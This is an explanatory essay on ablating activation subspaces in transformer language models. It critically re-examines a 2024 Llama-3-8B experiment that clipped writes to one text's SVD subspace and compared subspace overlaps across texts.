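# Side effects of removing activation subspaces on unrelated text in language models

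## Activations, subspaces and what it means to remove one

A language model computes each word it produces using long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can change while the model runs. For example, a researcher can find a set of directions in the space of activations that is associated with some text or behaviour, such as French or toxic language, delete the part of every activation that lies along those directions, and let the model continue with the rest. Removing a component of the activations in this way is called ablation. The text or behaviour that the directions came from is the ablation's target, and any other change, such as a change in the grammar of an answer about cooking, is a side effect. Experiments can test whether an ablation changes its target without affecting other text, but their results are hard to interpret without some geometry.

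### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes some text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. The negative logarithm of that product is the text's surprise. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines this term for any observer who holds probabilistic beliefs. With natural logarithms, a token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the surprise, and a token with probability one hundredth adds 4.6. Training lowers the model's average surprise on human writing. We can also judge an edit to the model by checking whether it raises the surprise of a fixed text.

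Llama-3-8B, the model in the next section's experiment, is a transformer, as are the other models discussed here. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream. The vector starts out as an embedding, which encodes little more than the token itself, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block (a small conventional neural network), which works on one position at a time. Both blocks do their work by addition:

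output = input + f(input)

The added vector, f(input), is the block's write. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and every write so far, and that layers communicate only through this sum. A write stays in the stream until another block adds its negative. The paper reports hints that some neurons do this, since their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so there are 64 writes at every position, two per layer.

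No block sees the raw sum, though. In *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced this family of models, every block first normalises its input with a function called RMSNorm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) gives the formula, leaving out a learned scale that the next weight matrix can absorb:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of dimensions and ‖h‖ the length of the vector. The function keeps the direction of h and sets its length to √d, which for Llama-3-8B is 64. It changes only the copy that enters the block, so the vector in the stream keeps its length. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

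### Projecting out and clipping

The stream's 4,096 coordinate axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. So it makes more sense to talk about directions (unit vectors, pointing anywhere) and subspaces. A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of some chosen directions. A single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace, and two perpendicular ones span a plane.

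To compute with a subspace of dimension k, pick k perpendicular unit vectors that span it and make them the columns of a matrix U. This is an orthonormal basis. The projection matrix is then

P = UUᵀ

and Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace. The multiplication happens in two steps: Uᵀh measures how far h extends along each of the k basis vectors, and U builds a vector back up from those k measurements. Any other orthonormal basis of the same subspace gives the same P. Applying P a second time does nothing further, and the sum of its diagonal entries (its trace) is k.

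*Projecting out* the subspace replaces h with h − Ph, which deletes the part of h inside the subspace. *Clipping* to the subspace replaces h with Ph, which keeps only that part.

Clipping to a subspace is the same as projecting out its complement, the subspace of all directions perpendicular to it. The complement's projection matrix is I − P, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Projecting out the complement therefore gives h − (I − P)h, which equals Ph. In practice, the two edits differ in how much they remove. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, projecting out one direction leaves 4,095 dimensions intact, while clipping to a subspace of 2,000 dimensions deletes 2,096. Evidence that the first edit is harmless therefore tells us very little about the second.

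Both edits differ from steering, which in its plain form adds the same multiple of a direction to every activation. Projecting out a direction u subtracts (u·h)u from an activation h, so the change is large when h extends far along u and zero when h is perpendicular to u. Removal might therefore be selective, because it would not affect a text whose activations have no component along u. It is hard to establish whether other texts meet that condition.

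It also matters where the projection is applied. One can project the residual stream itself, or project each block's output before adding it to the stream. The second option leaves the embedding's component in the deleted subspace intact, so later blocks can still read it.

### Ranking directions with the singular value decomposition

A researcher with a text and no list of directions needs a way to find the ones the text uses. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, SVD for short. Run the model on the text, collect the vectors of interest, and stack them as the rows of a matrix M. The decomposition factors M as

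M = AΣVᵀ

where A and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is diagonal, with entries (the singular values) in descending order. The columns of V are directions in activation space. Take every row's component along a given direction, square it, and add up the squares: the first column of V is the direction for which this total is largest. The second column is the best choice among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on down. The total that each direction captures is the square of its singular value.

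Suppose the data are the three vectors (3, 4, 0), (6, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two both point along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and their squared lengths are 25 and 100. The decomposition's first direction is therefore (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a total squared length of 125, even though it is not one of the original axes. The second direction is the third axis, with a total of 1, and the remaining direction has a total of 0. The vectors have three coordinates, but they all lie in a plane, and nearly all of their squared length is along one line.

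The first n columns of V form a matrix Vₙ, and Pₙ = VₙVₙᵀ projects onto the subspace they span. No other n-dimensional subspace preserves more of the total squared length of the rows. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) gets a subspace from a text in this way.

However, the ranking is by size, and a component's size need not match its effect on the model's predictions. tailcalled raises this as an open choice in the method, asking why directions should be ordered by singular value instead of by their importance for the probabilities. Activations on almost any text also share a large mean, which tends to dominate the top of the ranking even though it contains no information about the particular text.

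### Features as directions, and superposition

Deleting a direction should delete something meaningful if *features*, properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", correspond to directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this view, in which an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one per feature, and each weight is how strongly that feature is present.

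*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes up two dimensions, so projecting out one direction in that plane would flatten the circle but leave part of it in place. Many cases support the weak version, but almost no finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, location in that model, feature and dataset. They also insist on distinguishing features that researchers can read off the activations from features that the model uses to produce its output. Deleting a direction found by reading the activations may have no effect on the output.

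If features are at least mostly directions, a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular features, and a model presumably represents far more properties of text than that. Having more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it means the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks they trained. When features were sparse, meaning that each one was absent from most inputs, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, and the features interfered with each other.

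The directions of five features in two dimensions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each 72° from its neighbours. Levine uses this case to illustrate interference. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the reading along direction 1 is 1.31, because feature 2 adds 0.31 (the cosine of 72°).

Projecting out direction 1 to remove feature 1 also damages the other four features. Features 2 and 5 each lose about a tenth of their squared length, and features 3 and 4, which lie 144° from direction 1, each lose about two thirds. Only a line remains, and features 2 and 3 now point the same way along it, so a later layer can no longer distinguish a weak feature 2 from a strong feature 3.

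A two-dimensional picture greatly exaggerates how much features overlap. The number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension, as Levine explains, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number is still exponential when the next layer must be able to read each feature linearly. But some overlap remains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound: for d feature directions of unit length in m dimensions, the squared cosines between different directions, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least d(d − m)/m. With 4,096 dimensions and, purely for illustration, ten times as many features, the average squared cosine is at least 0.0002, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.015. That is tiny for any one pair, but a feature's squared cosines with all the others add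 up to at least 9 on average. Removing one direction from such a space would remove a small part of many features, and removing half the dimensions would remove about half the squared length of a typical feature.

These bounds apply to idealised features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy results, and nobody knows the true number of features in a model like Llama-3-8B.

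### What normalisation does to the part that was kept

Superposition affects what a deletion removes, but normalisation also changes the part of the activation that remains. It would do so even if all features were perpendicular to each other.

Take h = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Rescaled to length 1 it is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Project out the first axis, and h becomes (0, 4, 0). The second coordinate is still 4, exactly as before. But the vector now has length 4, and rescaling gives (0, 1, 0). The next block receives 1.0 in the second coordinate where it used to receive 0.8, an increase of a quarter, although the edit never touched that axis. (RMSNorm would multiply both figures by √3; the ratio is the same.)

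If the deleted part held a share r of the activation's squared length, everything that remains is larger after normalisation by a factor of 1/√(1 − r) than it would have been without the deletion. The increase is a negligible 0.5% when r is 1%, but 41% when r is 50%.

This effect also occurs in real models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied why deleting an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) often does less damage than expected, and examined the final normalisation as one cause. The models it studied use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate before rescaling. On the tokens tested, the final LayerNorm amplified what was left in 100% of cases when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 98.75% when it was replaced with the head's average output, and 90.66% when it was replaced with the head's output from another text.

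Researchers can isolate this effect by recording the normalisation denominators from an unedited run and reusing them in the edited one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2-small while searching for components that take over when others are removed. Freezing the denominators raised its score for identifying these components from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 is perfect), so the rescaling had been making the measurement less accurate.

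An edit can lengthen the stream as well as shorten it. Projecting a subspace out of the stream itself never lengthens it, by Pythagoras, but deleting part of a single write can, if that part pointed against the rest of the stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that swapping in a larger, opposing write shortens the stream at small doses and lengthens it at large ones, because the squared length of the injected vector eventually outweighs the cancellation. The amplification of what remains is an effect of deletion, and clipping to half the dimensions is a large deletion.

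All of this holds for any subspace. The SVD makes it easy to get one from a single text, and clipping then restricts every write the model makes to the directions that text used. This raises the question of how clipping affects the model on other texts.

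## Keeping only the dimensions one text uses: an experiment on Llama-3-8B

In May 2024 tailcalled, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, tried to find the part of Llama-3-8B's activation space that a single text uses. Earlier work on steering had found that adding a vector to the residual stream changes a model's output predictably, and that measuring vectors in the stream gives some indication of the topic. Directions therefore seem to carry meaning, so tailcalled expected the subspace a text uses to contain that text's meanings. One way to check is to keep only the part of the model's activations that lies in that subspace and read what the model writes.

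### From a text to a subspace

Each text consisted of a prompt from tailcalled and Llama's continuation, which made up most of the text. The four prompts are the examples in Meta's demonstration script for Llama 3: the starts of two sentences, one about the meaning of life and one about relativity, a message congratulating a team on a launch, and a short list of English words with French translations. Llama continued the meaning-of-life prompt with some sentences about happiness and following your heart.

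While the model processed a text, tailcalled recorded the writes at every layer and token position and stacked them as the rows of a matrix M with 4,096 columns. The singular value decomposition of M gave a list of directions ranked by singular value. In a first run on the meaning-of-life prompt, two singular values were much larger than the others, but most of the others were still too large to ignore. If a hundred or so directions had captured nearly everything, one could have replaced the network with a far smaller one.

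The next step was to clip every write to the first n directions:

output = input + f(input)Pₙ

Here Pₙ is the projection matrix from the previous section, now multiplied on the right because the writes are rows. At n = 4,096 it is the identity matrix, and the edit does nothing. At smaller n, the blocks can add to the residual stream only along the n directions in which this text's writes were largest. The edit leaves the embedding unchanged.

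tailcalled then had the clipped model score the original text, and compared its surprise with that of the unclipped model. With very few directions the surprise is high, and with all 4,096 it equals the unclipped level. A binary search finds where the two levels meet: test the middle of the range, keep the half that should contain the crossing, and repeat. Twelve tests are enough for 4,096 dimensions. For the meaning-of-life text the surprise dipped below the unclipped level at n = 1,886, and tailcalled took those 1,886 dimensions to be the subspace the text uses.

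The clip favours this text because it keeps the largest components of the writes that occurred while the model was processing the text. Some of the discarded components presumably raised the probability of other words, which would explain how a model with more than half of its dimensions deleted can assign the text a higher probability than the intact model does.

### Write sizes along the way

The surprise falls unevenly as n grows. For the meaning-of-life prompt, the author described roughly three stages. Up to about 300 dimensions, the probability of the text was low and jumped around. From 300 to about 1,500, it was steadier but still low. Between 1,500 and 2,000, it rose to the normal level and stayed there.

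To see why, the author measured the size of each block's writes before and after the clip. At the low end, little remained after the clip, and even before it the writes were somewhat smaller than usual, so the network was doing too little. In the middle range, both measurements grew enormously, then dropped suddenly at about the point where the probability of the text recovered.

The author's explanation is that some of the network's writes normally suppress runaway dynamics, and that clipping in the middle range breaks this suppression. This is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues had already found hints of neurons that erase earlier writes. But clipping alone does not undo a cancellation. If one block writes v and a later block writes −v, the clipped versions, vPₙ and −vPₙ, still add up to zero. The suppression fails only if one of the two writes escapes the clip, or if the later block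 reads a stream that the clip has changed and so writes something other than −v. The author did not test which of these happened, or whether a loss of suppression was the cause at all.

A model whose writes have exploded will score any text badly, so some of the dimensions between 300 and 1,886 may be needed only to keep the writes at a normal size and may have little to do with happiness or the meaning of life. The threshold of 1,886 could therefore mark where the model becomes stable, rather than where the subspace contains everything specific to the text.

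Singular values were also an imperfect guide to which dimensions matter. When the author deleted one dimension at a time and recorded the change in the text's probability, dimensions with larger singular values tended to have larger effects, but there were clear exceptions. Ranking the dimensions by these measured effects made the subspace larger, not smaller as expected, because the probability needed many more dimensions to reach a reasonable level. A compromise between the two rankings did not work well either. One likely reason is that the effects are not additive, because deleting a dimension can be harmless when others make up for it but harmful when those are deleted too.

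### What the clipped models wrote

The same search gave sizes for the other three texts. The author then had each clipped model generate text freely, once from the prompt of its own text and once without a prompt.

| Text | Dimensions kept | Share of 4,096 | Written from its own prompt | Written from no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of life | 1,886 | 46% | "to find happy. We is the meaning of life." | "I is the only way to be happy." |
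| French word list | 2,518 | 61% | "yellow => orange" | "the sum the the the The" |
| Launch message | 2,696 | 66% | "wanted to say you for the launch of the launch" | "The is a The is a The" |
| Relativity | 3,329 | 81% | "time is relative" | "the speed of an object is constant" |

Given its own prompt, the meaning-of-life model stayed on topic but wrote ungrammatically, and after a few sentences it produced little except "to be happy" and stray full stops. The launch model wrote several good sentences and some with a missing or wrong word, such as "I am very looking to be a part of the team." The relativity model, which had lost only 767 dimensions, wrote a fluent and correct account of the speed of light.

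The French model made a different kind of mistake, giving "fromage" for cheese several times and then for butter. It then translated green, black, purple and white correctly, but gave "orange" for yellow and "ble" for blue. The original text contains both colours with their correct translations, "jaune" and "bleu". So the clipped model mistranslated two words from the text that determined which dimensions to keep, even though its perplexity on that text was no higher than the intact model's.

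A clipped model can score a text normally and still write badly because surprise depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Two models can give that token the same probability and spread the rest completely differently over the other tokens. In free generation, the model will sooner or later pick one of those others. All four clipped models diverged from their source text within the first few words. The meaning-of-life model wrote "to find happy" instead of "to be happy", and the launch model wrote "wanted to say" instead of "wanted to congratulate". From then on, each model was processing a text whose writes had never been in the matrix, and the kept dimensions were not guaranteed to suit it. tailcalled later asked whether KL divergence would have been a better criterion. It compares the two models' whole distributions over the next token, so it would at least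 have measured this kind of difference.

The outputs generated without a prompt are a better test of whether the subspace holds the meaning of the text because, as tailcalled points out, the prompt "I believe the meaning of life is" may lead to talk of happiness regardless of the clipping. Without a prompt, the intact model mostly writes "Question:" followed by a garbled mathematics problem. The model clipped to the meaning-of-life subspace also began with "Question" but continued with a series of sentences about the only way to be happy. tailcalled concluded that the projection sort of works at restricting the model to a related region of meaning, though it often breaks.

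Only one of the four texts clearly supports this conclusion. The relativity text supports it weakly, and the launch and French texts do not support it. The relativity model produced a multiple-choice question on simple harmonic motion in which all four answers were "constant". Physics is closer to relativity than happiness is, but the intact model also tends to write quizzes. The launch model opened with a line resembling computer code and the French model with the start of a quiz, and both soon wrote almost nothing but "the" and "The". Neither output was visibly related to its text's subject.

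Nor does the amount of deletion explain the pattern. The meaning-of-life model had lost the most dimensions, and its unprompted output was easier to read than that of the French and launch models. The repetition in it is also less striking beside the original text, in which the intact Llama had already written "It is the only way to be happy" twice in a row. The kept dimensions were those of a repetitive text. (A later section takes up the causes of looping.)

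The results also depend on chance, because Llama generates each token partly at random. The intact model gave two different continuations of the meaning-of-life prompt in the author's runs. Meta's *Running Llama on Linux*, a guide to the demonstration script, gives a default temperature of 0.6, which makes the output more predictable but not deterministic. The author showed one sample for each clipped model and condition, and a second sample from the French model might have contained some French.

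### Which writes entered the decomposition

tailcalled called the work "kind of a null result", the product of a few days by someone new to hands-on experiments, and limited the claims to this method on this model. The disappointment was mainly about the comparison between texts, where the four subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones would. But the subspaces themselves also have a problem, which the author found after computing them. Because of a bug, only the writes of the attention blocks had entered the decomposition. The writes of the MLP blocks, half of all the writes in the model, were missing.

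The published size of 1,886 and sample outputs are unchanged from before this discovery, so they come from attention writes alone. It is less certain whether the clip applied to both kinds of write, because the formula covers any f(input) but the author mentions only the decomposition in the correction. If it did, it forced the MLP writes into directions chosen without regard to them.

How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of write are. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured both in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model here with the same 4,096 dimensions. They collected 10 million activation vectors from a large mixed collection of text, subtracted the mean, and ranked directions by singular value. Then they clipped one type of activation at that layer to the top directions and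 computed

(loss with zeros − loss with clipping) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where the loss is the average surprise per token, and "with zeros" means that they replaced the activation with zeros. The ratio is 0 if clipping does as much harm as deleting everything and 1 if it does none. Attention writes reached 0.99 with 39.1% of the dimensions, about 1,600. MLP writes needed 95.3%, about 3,900.

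So attention blocks write mainly into a limited part of the space, and MLP blocks into nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast with a second measure, the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, normalized to sum to 1. It equals the full number of dimensions if all singular values are the same, and falls as a few dominate. Across several families of models, the effective rank was around 60% of the dimensions for attention blocks and around 90% for MLP blocks.

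A decomposition that included the MLP writes would therefore probably have given larger subspaces. We can't estimate how much larger from Wang and colleagues' results, because they clipped a single layer and used millions of vectors from all sorts of text, whereas the Llama-3-8B experiment pooled all layers and used one short text. tailcalled mentions the pooling as a separate weakness, since a direction may mean different things in early and late layers.

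Another difficulty is that a subspace found from attention writes is only partly specific to the text it came from, because it also reflects the weights of the attention blocks. Wang and colleagues traced much of the low rank of attention writes to the output projection, the weight matrix that turns the combined results of the attention heads into a write. This matrix is the same for every text, so some directions within a given layer will be weak in the attention writes of any text.

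### More dimensions than rows

The author reported that the first run on the meaning-of-life prompt involved 2,272 writes. This number fits the bug exactly, since one write in each of 32 layers at each of 71 token positions gives 32 × 71 = 2,272. Including both blocks would have given 4,544. The prompt's seven words make seven tokens, and a marker that opens every text makes eight. According to Meta, the demonstration script generates 64 tokens by default. The model doesn't process the last of these, since nothing comes after it, so there are 8 + 64 − 1 = 71 positions.

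A matrix with 2,272 rows has at most 2,272 nonzero singular values, because its rows can't span more dimensions than that. The other 1,824 of the 4,096 directions in V are perpendicular to every write in the matrix, so the text contains no information about how to choose or order them. Software must still choose them to return a complete set. PyTorch, the library Meta's code runs on, does this by default, and according to its documentation for *torch.linalg.svd*, these vectors "can be arbitrary bases" of the remaining space. tailcalled must have had a complete set, because otherwise P₄₀₉₆ would not be the identity.

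The author did not give the number of rows for the other three texts. The figures below are estimates from a hand count of tokens in each prompt (about 12 for relativity, 20 for the launch message and 40 for the French list), assuming 64 generated tokens and attention writes only. Miscounting by one token changes an estimate by 32 rows.

| Text | Dimensions kept | Rows in the matrix (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
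| Meaning of life | 1,886 | 2,272 |
| French word list | 2,518 | about 3,300 |
| Launch message | 2,696 | about 2,650 |
| Relativity | 3,329 | about 2,400 |

The relativity subspace has over 900 more dimensions than its matrix allows. Miscounting tokens cannot explain the excess, because the text would need 30 more tokens than estimated to provide enough rows. The launch message's subspace is so close to its limit that it could be above or below it.

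Suppose first that the clip applied only to attention writes. Once n equals the number of rows, every recorded attention write lies entirely within the subspace. The first attention block's write passes through unchanged, so the first MLP block receives its usual input and produces its usual output, and the same holds for each later layer. The clipped model therefore gives the text the same probability as the intact model, apart from rounding errors. Above this limit, the search would be comparing two equal numbers and could stop anywhere, depending on rounding.

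If the clip also applied to MLP writes, extra dimensions could matter, because MLP writes extend outside the subspace of the attention writes and each added direction lets a little more of them through. But the software picked those directions arbitrarily, and a different choice would have let through different parts of the MLP writes and might have changed the threshold. Under either reading, 3,329 is not the number of dimensions that the relativity text uses.

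The subspaces for the meaning-of-life text and the French list are below their size limits, so they contain no arbitrary directions. Their sizes may still partly reflect the length of the text. The meaning-of-life subspace has 83% as many dimensions as its matrix has rows, and the French one has about 76%. A longer text would have more rows and could well need more dimensions. tailcalled suggested longer texts, larger models and separate decompositions for each layer as possible follow-ups.

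### Prompts the experiment left out

tailcalled gave each clipped model the prompt that its subspace came from, or no prompt. The experiment did not include, for instance, the French prompt under the meaning-of-life clip, and without such a run one cannot compare the damage to a subspace's own text with the damage to another text. There was no random control either. A random subspace of 1,886 dimensions might have ruined the output completely, or it might have produced similar broken English about some other subject.

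The unprompted runs come closest to a test on unrelated text. When clipped to the happiness, product launch or French subspace, the model failed to write the mathematics quiz that the intact model usually produces, which is unrelated to all three source texts. When clipped to the relativity subspace, it could still write a quiz, but not a sensible set of answers. tailcalled guessed that clipping had deleted grammatical skills that the source text didn't use, and then compared the subspaces of different texts, hoping to find the dimensions that most of them share.

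## How much the subspaces of different texts overlap

To find the dimensions that most texts share, tailcalled computed the overlap between two subspaces but described it as the dimension of their intersection. The intersection contains only the vectors that lie in both subspaces, while the overlap also partly counts directions that are close to the other subspace but not inside it. For subspaces as large as these, the two numbers can differ by hundreds.

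### Overlap and intersection

If P₁ and P₂ are the projection matrices of two subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = trace(P₁P₂) = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + …

The θs are the principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Their cosines are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, where U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, so no search is needed in practice. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) credits this result to Björck and Golub (1973).

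Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line. If one plane is tilted 60° from the other about that line, the principal angles are 0° and 60°, and the overlap is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The dimension of the intersection is the number of principal angles that equal zero, which is 1 here. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025), a paper on image recognition, counts shared directions this way.

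A subspace's overlap with itself equals its dimension. Many papers rescale the measure to run from 0 to 1. For example, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller of the two dimensions, so a value of 1 means the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

An overlap means little without knowing what chance would give. Keep the first subspace fixed, with dimension k₁, and average P₂ over every possible orientation of a k₂-dimensional subspace in d dimensions. No direction is favoured, so the average must be a multiple of the identity matrix, and since the trace of P₂ is k₂, that multiple is k₂/d. The expected overlap is therefore

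k₁k₂ / d

*Keep It CALM* (2026) states the rescaled version for two subspaces of equal dimension k, which is k/d.

The meaning-of-life subspace has 1,886 dimensions and the relativity subspace has 3,329. Two random subspaces of these sizes in a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of about 1,533. Their dimensions add up to 5,215, which is 1,119 more than the space has, so they must share at least 1,119 dimensions. Random subspaces share exactly that many, which accounts for 1,119 of the overlap. The other 767 dimensions of the smaller subspace lie at intermediate angles to the larger one and contribute the remaining 414, with an average squared cosine of 0.54.

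### Four texts compared in pairs

For each pair of texts, the table gives the smallest and largest possible overlaps and the chance value, which lies between them. The smallest is the intersection that the two subspaces must have because of their sizes, and the largest is the dimension of the smaller subspace.

| Pair of texts | Smallest possible | Expected by chance | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
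| Meaning of life, French list | 308 | 1,159 | 1,886 |
| Meaning of life, launch message | 486 | 1,241 | 1,886 |
| Meaning of life, relativity | 1,119 | 1,533 | 1,886 |
| French list, launch message | 1,118 | 1,657 | 2,518 |
| French list, relativity | 1,751 | 2,046 | 2,518 |
| Launch message, relativity | 1,929 | 2,191 | 2,696 |

tailcalled found that all six measured overlaps matched the chance value to within about 1%. The author found this hard to believe, since texts in English should at least have English in common.

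But the subspaces could share more structure than a match to within 1% suggests. (The calculations about random subspaces in the rest of this section are new, not tailcalled's.) The overlap between random subspaces hardly varies in a space this large. For the meaning-of-life and relativity pair, its standard deviation is about 0.3 dimensions. An error of 1% is about 15 dimensions, so random subspaces would have matched the prediction far more closely. The post doesn't give exact overlaps, so we can't tell how large the deviations were or whether they all went in the same direction.

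Suppose two texts share m directions, for grammar perhaps, and their subspaces are otherwise random. The expected overlap then rises by

m(d − k₁)(d − k₂) / (d(d − m))

For this pair, fifty shared directions add only about 5 to the overlap, or a third of a percent. Adding 1% would take about 150. The increase is small because the relativity subspace already contains 81% of the whole space, so it would include most of any fifty directions by chance. The row-count limit from the previous section makes shared directions even harder to detect, since about 900 of the relativity subspace's directions were arbitrary, and arbitrary directions push an overlap towards its chance value. The comparison could therefore have missed a small set of general-purpose directions, which was what tailcalled hoped to find.

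Overlap is easier to detect between smaller subspaces, because small random subspaces barely overlap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average principal angle of 88.7°, which is almost perpendicular, between small random subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the subspaces have four dimensions out of 5,120 and represent differences in persona, style or topic. The researchers found each kind of subspace separately in four domains (medicine, code, finance and sports). On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between domains was 0.513 for persona, 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, compared with 0.00078 expected by chance.

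The same pattern appears in Llama models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that 16-dimensional subspaces carrying the same variable in different tasks, such as the answer to a question about months or weekdays, were much closer together than 1,000 random pairs. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), the subspaces of different behaviours also had far more structure than a random baseline.

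Each of these subspaces represents one property or variable, whereas a subspace in the Llama-3-8B experiment was meant to hold everything a text uses. Activations can therefore share a lot of structure even if the overlap between any two of the large subspaces looks random.

### How many texts use each direction

tailcalled also suspected that pairs were the wrong thing to look at, and so combined all four subspaces. For n subspaces, add up the projection matrices:

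S = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

For any unit vector u, uᵀSu is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between u and the n subspaces. It is n if u lies in all of them and 0 if u is perpendicular to them all, so one can read it as a count of the texts whose subspaces contain u. To find the directions with the highest and lowest counts, one can stack orthonormal bases of the subspaces into one matrix and take its singular value decomposition. The squared singular values are the counts for these directions.

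With four texts, the highest count was about 4, the median was around 2.6, and the lowest was about an eighth of the highest. The dimensions of the four subspaces add up to 10,429, so the average count over all directions must be 2.55, or 64% of four.

Four texts are a small sample, so tailcalled left Llama-3-8B running overnight to write more without a prompt, reasoning that around 1,200 would give the frequency of each direction with an error of at most about 10%. It wrote 1,291 texts, mostly mathematics problems but with some variety. The singular values ran from about 36 down to 25. tailcalled had not saved the exact numbers, but the highest must have been slightly below 36, because 36² is 1,296 and there were only 1,291 texts. Squaring the singular values gives counts from about 1,290 down to 625. Some directions were in nearly every text's subspace, and the least-used direction had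 a count equal to 48% of the texts.

### The argument that no dimension belongs to one domain

From this tailcalled concluded that Llama-3-8B has no domain-specific dimensions. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A text uses a direction if the direction lies in that text's subspace.
2. The squared singular values count the texts that use each direction.
3. The lowest count is about half the number of texts.
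4. Only texts from one domain would use a direction specific to that domain, and they would make up much less than half of the sample.
5. Therefore no direction is specific to a domain.

The measured minimum is a lower bound for every direction in the space, including those the decomposition did not list, so a direction between two commonly used ones can't be rarely used.

However, a count includes partial overlaps, so it is not literally a number of texts. A count of 625 could mean that 625 of the 1,291 subspaces contain the direction completely and the others are perpendicular to it, or that every subspace contains 48% of the direction's squared length. The spectrum does not distinguish between these cases.

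A bigger problem is that a text can count as "using" a direction it does not need. If these subspaces also kept 64% of the dimensions on average (the post does not give their sizes), chance alone would put 64% of any direction's squared length inside each one. A direction that the model needs only for French could then still get a count of around 826 out of 1,291. So a high minimum count follows almost entirely from the size of the subspaces, and would appear whether or not some directions serve only one domain. A better test would be to ablate a direction and measure the effect on texts from several domains.

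The sample also makes the fourth step unreliable. Most of the texts were mathematics, so a direction used only for mathematics could be counted in well over half of them and be mistaken for a general one.

tailcalled did not push the conclusion very far, adding that some dimensions must at least be biased towards certain domains, as otherwise steering would not work and the clipped models would not have kept any of their topics. The spectrum is compatible with that, and equally compatible with stronger specialisation.

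### Whether the subspaces are random

The post's title says that each text uses a different "random" subspace, with the word in quotation marks. Free probability, a theory of large random matrices, predicts the spectrum that independent random subspaces would have, so we can check how well the word fits. If n such subspaces each keep a share p of the dimensions, and p is between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, the counts lie between

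(√((n − 1)p) − √(1 − p))² and (√((n − 1)p) + √(1 − p))²

In the theory's terms, this is the spectrum of a sum of free projections.

For four subspaces that each keep 64% of the dimensions, the formula gives a range from 0.62 to 3.94. With their actual sizes instead of the average, the range is 0.64 to 3.94. Both are close to the range of about 0.5 to 4 that tailcalled read off the plot. This test therefore can't distinguish the four texts' subspaces from random ones.

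The counts for the 1,291 texts vary too much to fit the formula. The formula gives a range of width 4√((n − 1)p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half and can't exceed about 72 for 1,291 texts. The measured counts covered a range of about 665, more than nine times as wide. Subspaces of unequal size would not explain the difference, because the variance of the counts is the sum of p(1 − p) over the texts, and no term in that sum can be larger than a quarter.

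A consistent preference for some directions is visible with more texts but not with four. Its effect on the counts grows in proportion to the number of texts, while chance differences grow only with the square root of that number. With four texts, chance alone spreads the counts over most of the range from 0 to 4.

The subspaces share structure, but the spectrum doesn't show what that structure is. Part of it may be the mean that all texts share. tailcalled did not subtract this mean before the decomposition, so its direction would get a count close to 1,291. At the low end of the spectrum, the attention blocks' output matrices make some directions weak in any text, which would matter if the bug that left out MLP writes also affected these texts. The texts were also all about mathematics, so a preference for directions useful in mathematics problems would look the same as a preference for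 directions useful in all language.

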